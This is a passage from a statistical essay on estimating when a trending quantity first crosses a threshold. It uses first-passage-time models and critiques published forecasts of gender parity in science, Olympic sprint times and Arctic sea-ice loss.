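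More years of data would narrow the interval considerably. If the same drift and standard deviation came from 80 past changes instead of 40, the interval would be 33 to 134 years. If the drift were known exactly, the interval would be 36 to 99 years. More frequent data would help much less. Hakoyama shows that the variance of the estimated drift is the yearly variance of the process divided by the number of years the record spans, however many observations it contains. Monthly figures for the same 40 years would improve the estimate of the standard deviation but leave the error in the drift unchanged, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values.

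### The crossing date as a random variable

The band describes the share in each year separately. A more direct approach is to work out the probability distribution of the crossing date itself. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models of this kind, in which an event happens when a randomly moving quantity first reaches a boundary. The time until this first crossing is called the first-passage time or first hitting time. In one example, a strike ends when the distance between the positions of management and labor reaches zero.

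Suppose for the moment that the drift c and the standard deviation σ are known, and that the share changes continuously instead of once a year. If the gap is g and the drift is positive, the first-passage time T of a random walk has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

f(t) = g / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(g − ct)² / (2σ²t))

The mean time to reach the threshold is g/c, the gap divided by the slope, and the variance is gσ²/c³. In the invented series, the mean is 60 years and the standard deviation is about 15 years. The distribution is skewed towards late dates, with a most likely time of about 54 years and a median of 58. The middle 95% runs from 35 to 95 years.

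This long right tail exists even though the drift is known. A path that falls behind the trend early has further to go and accumulates more random steps before it reaches the threshold, while a path that runs ahead crosses soon, and later steps can't change its crossing date. The pattern also appears outside random walks with constant drift. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth*, modeled how the errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is no longer useful. Their simulated first-passage times tended to have a longer tail on the late side, and the distribution became flatter as they raised the threshold.

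The probability of a first crossing by time t is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ct − g) / (σ√t)) + e^(2cg/σ²) × Φ((−ct − g) / (σ√t))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the formula that Hakoyama uses for extinctions, with the direction reversed for a rising share. The first term is the chance that the share is above the threshold at time t. The second is the chance that it crossed earlier but has since fallen back.

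If the drift is zero, the share will reach the threshold eventually, but the mean waiting time is infinite. With a gap of 0.898 and a standard deviation of 0.03, even the median is almost 2,000 years. If the drift is negative, the share may never get there. The chance that it ever does is

P(T < ∞) = e^(−2|c|g/σ²)

With a drift of −0.001 a year, the chance that the share ever reaches the threshold is about 14%. With a drift of −0.005, it is less than one in 20,000. Lee and Whitmore explain that in medical applications, the chance of never reaching the threshold can represent the proportion of patients whom a treatment has cured.

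In practice the forecaster does not know the drift. A simulation can include this uncertainty by drawing a different drift for each path before adding the random steps. Here the drifts come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.0047. For the invented series, the median first-passage time is still 58 years, but the 95% range widens from 35–95 years to 30–174 years. Fewer than one path in a thousand never crosses. If the standard deviation of the yearly changes is 0.05, the drift is zero or negative in about 3% of paths, and about 2% of paths never cross.

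Even a tiny chance of never crossing makes the mean waiting time infinite, so the forecaster should report the median. Removing the paths that never cross still leaves an infinite mean, because some of the remaining paths have drifts very close to zero. It also makes crossings look more likely and earlier than they are. In one of Hakoyama's examples, a growing population of 100 has less than a 0.01% chance of falling to a single individual within 50 years, but the chance is 66% among only those populations that would eventually fall that far.

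### How much a short record can establish

Ecologists have long disputed whether a short record can support such probabilities at all, and Hakoyama reviews the debate. In 1999 Ludwig warned that confidence intervals for extinction probabilities become very wide when the time series is short. A year later, Fieberg and Ellner concluded that estimates are reliable only for horizons of about 10% to 20% of the monitoring period. For the invented 40-year series, that would be four to eight years, far short of the 60 years to the central crossing date.

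Hakoyama answers that the required length of record also depends on how close the probability is to zero or one. In the invented series, the chance of reaching 45% within 60 years is about 1% if the true drift is at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and about 99% if it is at the upper end. We can therefore tell almost nothing from the data about whether the share will cross within 60 years. But the chance of a crossing within 20 years is below 0.2% at either end, so the same 40 years of data are enough to rule out an early crossing if the model is right.

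Forecasters who can't give a useful date may still be able to say something useful about the next two decades. A central date of "60 years from now" hides this, because the data are least informative that far ahead.

### Three ways to get a date

The methods described so far give similar central dates for the invented series but different ranges:

| Method | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
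| Average path reaches 45% | 60 years | none |
| Edges of the yearly band reach 45% | 60 years | 31 to 188 years |
| First crossing on each simulated path | 58 years | 30 to 174 years |

The simulated dates assume that the share changes continuously. If the share were measured only once a year, the dates would be up to about three years later, because yearly figures miss brief crossings of the threshold between measurements.

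The average path gives only one date, and it tends to cross the threshold later than a typical individual path because averaging cancels out the random swings that carry individual paths there early. The difference is only two years in the invented series, but it was much larger in the rainfall projections from 19 climate models that de la Peña analyzed. For the Mediterranean, the average of the 19 paths reached the threshold in 2035, but the median of the individual crossing dates was 2018. For the American Southwest, the dates were 2018 and 2011. Three of the southwestern paths never crossed, which made the mean crossing date infinite. Leaving them out gave a mean of about 2005, six years before the median for all 19.

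The edges of the band give a range of dates for the first crossing, but not strictly a 95% interval. The lower edge reaches 45% in the year when the share has a 97.5% chance of being above 45%. That 97.5% excludes paths that crossed earlier and have since fallen back below 45%. The chance of having crossed by a given year is therefore at least as high as the chance of being above 45% in that year, so the band puts both ends of the range too late. In year 60, the chance of having crossed is about 53%, and the chance of being above 45% is about 50%.

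The distinction matters most when the drift is uncertain. If the drift has a standard deviation of 0.05, it may be negative, so the chance that the share is above 45% never exceeds about 97.1% at any future date. The lower edge of the band therefore never reaches the threshold. But about 98% of paths cross it at some point, so the first-crossing distribution still has a 97.5% point, although it is extremely far in the future.

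Population biologists have separate names for the two probabilities. *A comparison of population viability measures* uses "risk of decline" for the proportion of simulation runs in which a population ends a period at or below a threshold, and "quasi-extinction" for the proportion in which it drops below the threshold at least once during the period.

The invented series has about a 15% chance of crossing 45% within 40 years. Multiplying together the chances of being below 45% in each year and subtracting the result from one gives 56%. That figure is too high because the calculation assumes that the years are independent, but a share that is well below 45% one year will almost certainly be below it the next.

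According to Perez-Diaz and colleagues, assuming independence in this way ignores the history of the path. Two thirds of the recent machine-learning forecasting models they surveyed produce only a single value or a separate distribution for each future date. An ARIMA model avoids this limitation because its equation specifies how the years are related.

### First crossing and lasting crossing

A share that reaches 45% may fall below it again, and people who ask when a field will reach parity probably want to know when it will stay there. The date of the last crossing, after which the share stays above the threshold, has its own distribution. *Time Reversal and Last Passage Time of Diffusions* (2017) studies such dates for credit risk, where the last time a company's leverage passes a certain level can serve as a warning of default.

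For a random walk with a known positive drift, the average time between the first and last crossings of the threshold is σ²/c². In the invented series, this is 0.03²/0.015², or four years. If the data has only one figure a year, the average falls to about two years, because many of the returns below the threshold are too brief to appear. This gap grows quickly as the drift gets smaller. At a drift of 0.0057 a year, the lower end of its confidence interval, the gap averages about 28 years in continuous time.

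The band describes an equal mixture of first and last crossing dates if the drift is known and the forecaster treats the chance of being above the threshold in each year as the chance of having crossed by then. The dates then follow the Birnbaum–Saunders distribution, which engineers use for the time until a crack in metal grows to a critical length. *Birnbaum-Saunders Distribution* (Balakrishnan and Kundu, 2018) describes a result by Desmond that this distribution is an equal mixture of two others. One is the inverse Gaussian distribution of the first crossing. The other gives more weight to long waiting times, and for a random walk it is the distribution of the last crossing.

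A growing crack crosses a threshold length only once, because cracks do not shrink. A share can rise and fall, so it may cross its threshold several times, and the forecaster has to choose between predicting the first crossing and the last. The first is easy to recognize when it happens, but nobody can be sure that a crossing is the last until long afterwards. A practical compromise is to define the date as the start of the first run of, say, five consecutive years above the threshold, and to record that date on each simulated path.

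## Published forecasts of gender parity in science

Several research groups have forecast when women will make up about half of authors or professors in a scientific field. Their dates range from a few decades to more than three centuries away. Each group fitted a curve to past shares and took the date when the curve reached that level. None simulated individual paths of the share to find when each would first reach it. Each published interval covers only part of the uncertainty in the date, and which part differs between groups.

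### The 2019 forecast for computer science

The preprint by Wang and colleagues covers 2.87 million computer science papers with 8.24 million author entries. The auto.arima function selected an ARIMA(2,1,2) model, which predicts each yearly change from the previous two changes and the previous two forecast errors. With the ceiling fixed at 50%, the projection reaches 45% around 2137, with a 95% interval from 2109 to 2172.

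The effect of past changes and shocks normally fades within a few years, so the drift largely determines a forecast this long, and we can check the date by hand. GeekWire's rounded figures put women's share at about 17% at the start of the series and 27% at the end. On the scaled logit with a ceiling of 50%, these become −0.663 and 0.160, and the 45% threshold becomes 2.197. The series contains 48 yearly changes, so:

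- drift: (0.160 + 0.663) / 48 = 0.01716 a year
- waiting time: (2.197 − 0.160) / 0.01716 = about 119 years

Counting from 2018 gives 2137, the published date. The match is partly luck, because small changes in the first or last share move the date by more than a decade. The date would be 2125 if the first share were 16%, and 2151 if it were 18%. If the last share were 28% instead of 27%, the date would be 2122. The last share is also the least complete, because the data stop in June 2018.

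A random walk on this scale with a known drift and a yearly standard deviation of 0.025 gives the same 95% interval as the published one, 2109 to 2172. The published interval therefore appears to leave out the error in estimating the drift from 48 changes, as R's ARIMA functions do by default. Including this error would widen the interval to about 2096 to 2236, more than doubling its width from 63 years to about 140.

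### How the ceiling affects the date

An S-shaped curve is steepest at half its ceiling, which is 25% when the ceiling is 50%. Women's share had already passed 25%, so in this model its growth can only slow. By the hand calculation, the share rises by about 0.21 percentage points a year at 27%, 0.14 at 40% and less than 0.08 at 45%.

Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating the projection with other ceilings. They reported that parity would still be reached around 2100 even if women eventually wrote 90% of papers. This suggests that the ceiling matters only moderately, but the threshold they used for parity also changed, from 45% with a ceiling of 50% to 50% with higher ceilings.

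The hand calculation can separate the two effects:

| Ceiling | Share reaches 45% | Share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or lower | never | never |
| 47% | 2174 | never |
| 50% | 2137 | never |
| 60% | 2104 | 2137 |
| 70% | 2093 | 2117 |
| 90% | 2085 | 2102 |
| 100% | 2082 | 2099 |

The date of 2102 for a ceiling of 90% agrees with the published "around 2100". With the threshold held at 45%, raising the ceiling from 50% to 90% makes the crossing 52 years earlier, rather than the 37 years that the published comparison suggests. Below 50%, each one-point reduction in the ceiling delays the crossing by more than the last, and if the ceiling is 45% or lower, the share never reaches the threshold. The preprint's interval, 2109 to 2172, does not include uncertainty about the ceiling, and it excludes the central date for every ceiling of 60% or more in the table.

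### The 2021 version

The later version by Wang and colleagues uses 11.8 million papers and no longer fixes the ceiling. They fitted the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a ceiling between 30% and 100%, a range based on trends in other fields. The average projection reaches 45% around 2124. The upper edge of the 95% interval reaches that share in 2065, and the lower edge does not reach it within the projected period.

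The central date moved by only 13 years, but the interval went from 63 years wide to having no late end. The open-ended interval is more realistic, although part of the change comes from the chosen range of ceilings. A share with a ceiling of 45% or lower can never reach 45%. If every ceiling between 30% and 100% was equally likely, about a fifth of the fits ruled out parity before any data were used. Those fits pull the lower edge down, but they are not evidence that women's share will level off so soon.

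The average projection eventually passes 45% because it levels off at the average ceiling, about 65%, even though a fifth of the separate projections never reach 45%. The average curve crosses 45% in 2124, but the date when an average curve crosses a threshold can differ from the typical crossing date of the separate curves, as de la Peña found for rainfall.

Wang and colleagues also obtained the interval by averaging the intervals from all the fits, which can hide how much the forecast depends on the ceiling. If one ceiling gives an interval of 28% to 30% for the share in 2100 and another gives 50% to 60%, averaging the endpoints produces an interval of 39% to 45%, which overlaps neither. An interval that allowed for both ceilings would need to run from about 28% to 60%.

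The corpus changed along with the ceiling. The preprint used papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, while the later version drew on a much broader collection and used Microsoft Academic's classification to identify computer science papers. The wider interval could come from the ceilings, the new data or both.

A rough calculation suggests that the changes to the model and the corpus both affected the dates. If we apply the sampled ceilings to the preprint's rounded shares and yearly variation, the central date moves from 2137 to about 2106 and the early end of the interval from 2109 to about 2085. The published dates are 2124 and 2065, so the new corpus probably shows a slower rise with more variation from year to year. Confirming this would require fitting both versions of the model to both corpora, which neither version of the paper reports.

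The later version is also more cautious about the trend. Wang and colleagues say that growth may have slowed in the last five years of data, and they call it optimistic to assume that the share will keep rising towards parity. They describe the projection as a sign that the gap will probably not close soon without intervention, rather than as a definitive date.

### Errors in counting women by first name

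Both versions depend on Gender API, a database that estimates how likely a first name is to belong to a woman. Dividing ambiguous names, such as Taylor, between women and men works well if authors called Taylor are women as often as other people called Taylor. In a field where most authors are men, authors called Taylor are probably women less often, so the method counts too many women.

Wang and colleagues estimated that women were 20% of computer science authors in the early 1950s. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025) gives evidence that this estimate is much too high. It reports that other counts put the share at 1.7% or 1.8%, about a tenth of the estimate, and that women earned fewer than 3% of US doctorates in computer science from 1966 to 1970.

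The projections use only data from 1970 onwards, but the estimated drift depends on the 1970 share, which the same bias could affect. If women's true share in 1970 was 10% rather than 17%, and the 2018 figure was correct, the hand calculation would give 2081 instead of 2137.

Another error works in the opposite direction. In the preprint, Gender API's average confidence in its classifications fell from about 90% in 1970 to 85% in 2018, which Wang and colleagues attribute to more East Asian authors, whose first names are often ambiguous in the Latin alphabet. Suppose that 10% of authors have names that are more likely to be female. At 90% confidence, the measured share of women is

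0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%

At 85% confidence, the same calculation gives 22%, so the measured share has risen by four points although the mix of names has not changed. Women's measured share rose by about ten points over the whole period, so such an error could account for a substantial part of the trend. The published intervals do not account for either error.

### The biomedical forecast

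In the preprint, Wang and colleagues forecast that biomedicine will reach gender parity in 2048, with an interval of 2045 to 2051. They fitted a random walk with drift to the yearly shares from 11.63 million papers in the 1,000 most cited Medline journals. The interval is narrow because those shares rose steadily, not because the papers had so many authors.

The model estimates the drift from at most 16 yearly changes and extends it for 30 years, almost twice as long as the record. Allowing for error in that estimate widens the interval only slightly, to about 2044–2054. But nothing in those changes shows whether the rise will stay steady until 2048.

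### Forecasts for many disciplines

Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser (2018) made similar forecasts for more than a hundred disciplines in *The gender gap in science*. They identified the gender of 35.5 million author entries in PubMed, a biomedical database, from 2002 to 2016, and of 1.1 million entries on the preprint server arXiv from 1991 to 2016. They left out any name that did not belong to one gender at least 95% of the time, rather than dividing ambiguous names between genders. A check against 372 authors whose gender other researchers had looked up by hand found one error.

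They assumed that the share of women, p, follows the curve

p = e^(0.5rt) / (2e^(0.5rt) + c)

where t is the number of years since the start of 2000, r sets how fast the share changes and c sets when. If r is positive, the exponential terms eventually become so large that c hardly matters, and p approaches one half. This is the same kind of curve that Wang and colleagues used in 2019, with a ceiling of 50%.

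Holman and colleagues chose that ceiling because they expected disciplines heading towards parity to level off there. But in their data, women were already more than half of the authors in speech-language pathology and in PubMed's social sciences category, and their share was still rising in both.

The study's best-known result is for senior physicists, taken to be the last-named authors on physics preprints. Women were about 13% of these authors, and their share was rising by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. The extended curve comes within five percentage points of parity after 258 years, with a 95% interval of 194 to 383 years.

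This interval is asymmetric, as expected when dividing by an uncertain slope. A wait of 258 years means covering 0.39% of the distance each year, measured on the scaled logit. The ends of the interval correspond to 0.52% and 0.26% a year. Although these rates are equally far from 0.39%, the late end of the interval is almost twice as far from the central date as the early end.

Holman and colleagues calculated the interval with a bootstrap: they resampled their data 1,000 times, fitted the curve to each sample and recorded how much the dates varied. This measures how the date might have changed if the database had contained a somewhat different set of papers. But every sample covers the same calendar years. If physics departments happened to hire unusually few women in some of those years, the shortage appears in all 1,000 samples, and the fitted curves include it as part of the trend. The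 interval therefore leaves out past and future process noise, and uncertainty about the curve's ceiling and shape.

Some of the forecasts are also based on only a few years of data. The study made a projection wherever it had at least 100 papers in total and at least 50 authors of known gender a year for five years. Five years of data can give a precise estimate of the share if there are enough authors, but they show little about how much the trend varies from decade to decade.

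Holman and colleagues left the date out of their charts when the data could not show whether a share was rising or falling. That is better than giving a date with a misleading interval, but it means the dates readers see come from disciplines with clearer trends, which is the selection effect that Franz warned about.

Holman's article for the World Economic Forum, *Closing the gender gap in science could take generations*, puts parity 52 years away in surgery, 60 in mathematics, 280 in computer science and 320 in nursing, where men are the minority. The computer science forecast falls in the 2290s, about 160 years later than the 2019 preprint's, although both assume a ceiling of 50%. Wang and colleagues cite the earlier study as finding that parity is more than 100 years away, which is true but doesn't show how far apart the dates are.

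The data probably explain much of the gap. Most of the arXiv record begins in 1998, and it includes only papers that authors chose to post there. The share of women differs by up to 20 percentage points between subfields. If a subfield with few women starts posting more of its papers on arXiv, women's overall share falls even if their share within each subfield stays the same.

### Straight-line forecasts

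In *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016) studied hiring instead of authorship. They collected data on the careers of 2,659 computer science professors at 205 universities in the United States and Canada and calculated women's share of new assistant professors from 1970 to 2011. A straight line fitted to these shares rises by 0.43 percentage points a year and reaches 50% about 60 years after 2012, with a 95% interval of 30 to 100 years.

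The data average only 63 hires a year, so chance has a large effect on each year's share. If women make up 20% of hires in the long run, a single year's share will typically be about five percentage points above or below that. This helps explain why the interval is wide even though the model is simple. The interval allows for error in the line but assumes the trend is straight and will stay straight for up to a century.

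The sample may also make the line too steep. Way and colleagues started from a list of people who were professors in 2011, so the data include only those 1970s hires who were still in their posts decades later. If women had left more often than men, the data would understate the share of women among early hires. The rise would then look faster than it was, and the forecast date would be too early.

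They expected parity among professors of all ranks 30 to 40 years later, when the first equally divided group of assistant professors begins to retire. This estimate relies on the length of academic careers rather than on the fitted line, and it also requires assuming that women and men stay in their jobs at similar rates.

Fitting a straight line can also produce a narrow interval. In *Gender and Collaboration Patterns in a Temporal Scientific Authorship Network* (2020), Bravo-Hermsdorff, Felso and colleagues fitted lines to data from 16 operations research journals. They projected that women's share of new authors would reach parity in 2062, with a standard deviation of five years, and their share of all authorships in 2083, with a standard deviation of three. They called this a crude extrapolation and calculated the errors only from the uncertainty in each line's slope and intercept. A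 95% interval for the second date would run from about 2077 to 2089, which is only 12 years wide for an event more than 60 years away.

### Why the dates are not directly comparable

The forecasts concern different people and use different definitions of parity:

| Forecast | Population | Threshold | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | computer science author entries | 45% | 2137 | 2109 to 2172 |
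| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | computer science author entries, larger corpus | 45% | 2124 | 2065 to beyond the projection |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | author entries in leading Medline journals | 45% | 2048 | 2045 to 2051 |
| Holman and colleagues | last authors of physics preprints | 45% | about 2274 | about 2210 to 2399 |
| Way and colleagues | new computer science assistant professors in North America | 50% | about 2072 | about 2042 to 2112 |
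| Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues | authorships in operations research journals | 50% | 2083 | about 2077 to 2089 |

New assistant professors should reach parity before authors do, because most of the people who publish in a given year entered the field years earlier. The 21-year gap between new authors and all authorships in the operations research journals shows how long this delay can be. Counting authorships also gives more weight to people who publish often, who are disproportionately men in the operations research data.

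Changing only the threshold can shift a forecast date by decades. With a threshold of 45%, the line for new assistant professors would reach it about 12 years earlier. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, uses a "parity zone" of 40% to 60%, according to an interview published by the International Publishers Association. Lowering the threshold to 40% moves the date calculated by hand for the 2019 preprint from 2137 to 2089.

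### How the projections compare with recent data

The changes forecast for computer science authors are still too small to test. By the hand calculation, the 2019 model gives a rise in women's share from 27% in 2018 to 28.5% in 2025, with a 95% range of about 27% to 30%. Even a share that had not changed since 2018 would be close to the edge of that range. A new count would need to use the same papers and treat names the same way, because differences in method could easily exceed the predicted rise of 1.5 points.

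*Female participation in science in the past 125 years* (Bittmann and Bornmann, 2026), the most recent broad count, analyzed 223 million publications from 1900 to 2025 in the open database OpenAlex. Women's share of authors was over 40% across all fields but barely above 30% in the physical sciences, where OpenAlex places computer science. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025) likewise found that the smallest increases between 1975 and 2020 were in a group of fields that includes computer science, physics and engineering. Both results are compatible with a date in the next century, but they can't distinguish 2124 from 2137.

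Bittmann and Bornmann found that the drift in women's share of corresponding authors, who take main responsibility for a paper, was not constant. The share grew by about 0.4 percentage points a year from 1980 to the early 2000s, then by about 0.7, and recently by about 0.2. A share five points below its threshold would take about 7 years to reach it at the fastest of these rates and 25 years at the slowest. The forecast date would therefore have depended heavily on when the data ended.

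Women's share of new authors may have started to fall. *Women's first publications in decline after decades of growth*, a blog post by Draux for the data company Digital Science, reports that women's share of first-time authors across all fields rose from 30.2% in 2000 to 40.3% in 2021, then fell to 37.4% in 2023. The two-year decline may be temporary, and changes in how well software recognizes names could have contributed to it. If the decline continues, it will slow the rise in women's share of all authors for years, as these newcomers make up a growing part of the workforce.

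For biomedicine, whether the forecast looks right depends on the database. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) reports that women were 38.7% of PubMed authors from 2020 to 2024. To reach 45% by 2048, that share would have to rise by about 0.24 points a year, which is plausible. But in the OpenAlex data, women's share had already reached about 45% in the life sciences and nearly 50% in the health sciences by around 2020. By that count, women had already reached the share that the preprint forecast for between 2045 and 2051. The two databases cover different journals and the researchers classified names differently, so neither count settles whether the forecast was right. The gap between the counts equals more than 25 years of progress at the required rate, while the published interval is six years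 wide.

The hiring forecast is easier to check because the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments in North America, surveys them every year. The line that Way and colleagues fitted implies that women would be about 28% to 30% of new assistant professors in 2025. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports 59 women among 229 new assistant professors of known gender, or 25.8%. With so few hires, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points in either direction, so the result is consistent with both the line and much slower progress.

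Women's share of all assistant professors has risen faster than the line. In a fixed group of 89 departments, it grew from 24.8% in 2020 to 28.4% in 2025, or about 0.7 percentage points a year, according to CRA's *Faculty Demographics*. However, women made up a smaller share of the 2025 hires than of existing assistant professors. If their share of hires stays at that level, and women and men leave the rank at similar rates, the rise will stop well short of parity.

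## How the date changes with the model

The 60-year wait for the invented series depends on the assumption that the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. This S-shaped curve becomes a straight line on the logit scale. The intervals for the wait don't allow for the assumption being wrong. Other curves fit the same 40 years of data about equally well. Some reach 45% sooner, some take a century longer, and some never reach it.

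### One series, several curves

The share in the invented series is now 25% and is rising by about 0.28 percentage points a year. One way to compare curves is to start each at today's share and pace. A straight line then reaches the threshold, 20 points away, in about 71 years (20 / 0.28).

On a logistic curve with ceiling a, the yearly gain in a share F is

gain = k × F × (1 − F/a)

where k sets the speed. With a ceiling of 50%, F × (1 − F/a) is 0.125 today, so k has to be 0.0028 / 0.125, or about 0.0225, to match the current pace. The wait is the distance on the scaled logit divided by k:

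(ln(0.45/0.05) − ln(0.25/0.25)) / 0.0225 = 2.197 / 0.0225 = about 98 years

In practice nobody knows today's pace exactly, and a forecaster would use the whole record. In the last column of the table, each curve therefore passes through the first and last figures, 15.5% and 25%.

| Curve | Wait, matching today's pace | Wait, matching the first and last figures |
|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 52 years | 49 years |
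| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 60 years | 60 years |
| Straight line | 71 years | 84 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 74 years | 80 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 98 years | 110 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 46% | 147 years | 171 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 45% or lower | never | never |

The straight line reaches the threshold later than the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% because the logistic curve gets steeper until the share reaches 50%. The two waits for the straight line differ because the share gained an average of 0.24 points a year over the 40 years but is now gaining 0.28.

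### Why the data cannot settle the ceiling

Over the 40 years of data, the curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% differ by less than the typical random change in a single year. Halfway through the record, the largest gap between any two curves in the last column is only about 0.6 percentage points, between constant percentage growth and the straight line.

A low ceiling should reveal itself by slowing the rise. If the ceiling is 50%, the ordinary logit rises by an average of 0.0157 a year in the first 20 years and 0.0142 in the last 20. If the ceiling is 100%, the average is the same in both halves. The forecaster would have to detect a difference of 0.0015, but its standard error is

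0.03 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.0095

which is about six times as large. For the slowdown to stand out by two standard errors, the yearly variation would have to be less than a twelfth of what it is.

Automatic model selection doesn't help either. With 40 yearly changes, adding a parameter for the ceiling improves the AICc only if it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3. Any extra parameter raises it somewhat by chance, and a true ceiling of 50% would add only about 0.03 to that on average. Selecting by AICc will therefore usually leave out the ceiling parameter, whether the true ceiling is 50% or 100%.

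In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain such fits are. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

To use the rule, the forecaster must already know roughly where the ceiling is, to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. Even then, an error of 20% is large. If the best estimate of the invented series' ceiling is 50%, twice the current share, a 20% error puts the ceiling anywhere from 40% to 60%. The share would then reach the threshold in 80 years at the earliest, and might never reach it. The rule also applies only to data that come from an S-curve, so it leaves out the error from choosing the wrong kind of curve.

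Fitting programs also generally flatten the curve too early and too low, according to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), which draws on more than 15,000 fits to historical data. The forecast crossing date is then too late, or the curve never crosses the threshold. Modis compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast made this way for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis counts this as bad luck within the expected error, which is fair, but an 18% error in a ceiling can change whether the forecast share reaches its threshold at all.

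Forest researchers face the same problem when they estimate carbon payback periods, the time regrowing trees take to reabsorb the carbon released by burning wood. Rolls (2020) re-examined a well-known model and found that its growth curves were uncertain for slow-growing forests whose data stopped before the trees matured. The main payback estimates depended heavily on how the modelers fitted those curves.

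### The sprint of 2156

A forecast about Olympic sprinters shows how much a crossing date can depend on choosing a straight line. It concerns two running times instead of one share, but the arithmetic is the same, because the date depends on the gap between the times and how fast it closes.

*Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (Tatem, Guerra and colleagues, 2004) fitted one straight line to the men's winning times in the Olympic 100 meters and another to the women's. Women's times had fallen faster, and the extended lines cross just before the 2156 Games, when the women's winner would run 8.079 seconds and the men's 8.098. The 95% interval for the crossing date runs from 2064 to 2788.

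The forecasts in the paper are enough to reconstruct the central date. For 2008 the lines give 10.57 seconds for women and 9.73 for men, a gap of 0.84. From then until 2156 the women's line falls by 0.0168 seconds a year and the men's by 0.0110, so the gap closes by 0.0058 a year:

0.84 / 0.0058 = about 145 years after 2008

The interval extends 92 years before the central date and 632 years after it because the divisor is a small difference between two uncertain slopes.

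Peter Atkinson, one of the four authors, said in the University of Southampton's press release *women tracking men* (2004) that the analysis had taken uncertainty into account. The interval allows for error in the position and slope of the two lines, but not for the possibility that the lines will bend. Tatem and colleagues had tried other curves and found no evidence that extra parameters improved the fit significantly. In *Data Trends Suggest Women Will Outrun Men in 2156*, Tatem told *Scientific American* that the study was a purely academic exercise and that no other model fitted as well. But women first ran the event at the Games in 1928, so there were only 18 women's winning times. With so few figures, a real bend can go undetected, as with the ceiling in the invented series.

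Two replies in *Nature* criticized the straight lines. Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, pointed out that, by the same analysis, sprinters would finish in less than zero seconds from about 2636. The women's line reaches zero in that year, which falls inside the published interval, so the line is negative for the last century and a half of the interval.

The other reply came from Weia Reinboud, a high jumper, who made the case at greater length in *Progression in Athletics?* on the website at-a-lanta.nl. Reinboud objected that Olympic finals supply one result every four years, so a single unusual race has too much influence, and that averages of the ten best performances each year showed women's progress had slowed since about 1985. There was also reason to expect a slowdown, because each additional weekly training session improves an athlete's performance by less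 than the one before, and the same is probably true of the sport as a whole.

### A rival curve for the same races

*Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* (Radicchi, 2012) models winning times as approaching a limit. At each Games, the winner closes a fraction of the gap between the previous winning time and the limit, on average about 4% for men and 5% for women in the 100 meters. The fraction varies, and is negative when the winning time is slower than the last. Radicchi assumed that these fractions follow a normal distribution and chose the limit that made them fit it best.

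The best estimates of the limits are 8.28 seconds for men and 9.72 for women, so Radicchi concluded that women will always be slower. Of two curves fitted to winning times from the same competition, one therefore predicts that women will overtake men in 2156 and the other predicts that they never will.

The limits are much less certain than the conclusion suggests. For women, the data are also compatible with unrealistically low limits. At the 5% level, Radicchi could say only that the women's limit is below 10.31 seconds, which does not rule out a limit below the men's. For men, the method no longer gives a clear best value without the results from Games before 1928. A curve that levels off is more plausible than one that passes through zero, but the winning times alone don't establish where it levels off.

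Later races have fit a slowdown better than a straight line. The men's and women's winners in Beijing in 2008 ran 9.69 and 10.78 seconds, according to The Conversation. The men's time was close to the straight-line forecast. The women's time was 0.21 seconds slower than forecast, just inside the margin of 0.23 that Tatem and colleagues had given. The gap between the two times was 1.09 seconds, compared with a forecast of 0.84.

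Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a teaching case study, refitted the men's and women's trend lines after three more Olympic Games. The men's line hardly changed, but the women's became flatter, which made the predicted crossing date more than eighty years later. Every new result had fallen within the original confidence intervals, so a model's predictions for the next few races can look acceptable even when its crossing date could still change greatly.

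At the 2024 Paris Games, the winning times in the 100 metres were 9.79 seconds for men and 10.72 seconds for women. The gap of 0.93 seconds was larger than the 0.75 seconds the original trend lines gave for 2024, and larger even than the gap they gave for 2008.

Radicchi's paper appeared just before the 2012 Games and predicted winning times of 9.63 seconds for men and 10.73 for women. The winners ran 9.63 and 10.75. The predictions were impressively accurate, but repeating the Beijing times would have been wrong by only 0.06 and 0.03 seconds, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the limits.

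The gap has also stopped closing in larger sets of results. Hallam and Amorim (2022), in *Expanding the Gap*, compared the top 20 men and women each year and found that the gap in the 100 meters stayed between 9.75% and 11% from 2001 to 2020. They suggest that doping may have artificially narrowed the gap in the 1980s, before random testing began in 1989. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, reports that the gap between men's and women's world records is about the same as in 1990 in every Olympic running event. Rohrer also cites an earlier straight-line forecast, published in *Nature* in 1992, that women would overtake men in the marathon in 1998.

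### Lines and curves for Arctic sea ice

Diebold and Rudebusch compared curves more carefully when forecasting an ice-free Arctic. They fitted straight lines and quadratic curves, which allow the decline to speed up or slow down, to monthly sea-ice extent from November 1978 to October 2019. Extent is the total area of ocean cells that are at least 15% covered by ice. September ice, the lowest of the year, reaches zero just after 2072 on the straight line and in 2045 on the quadratic curve.

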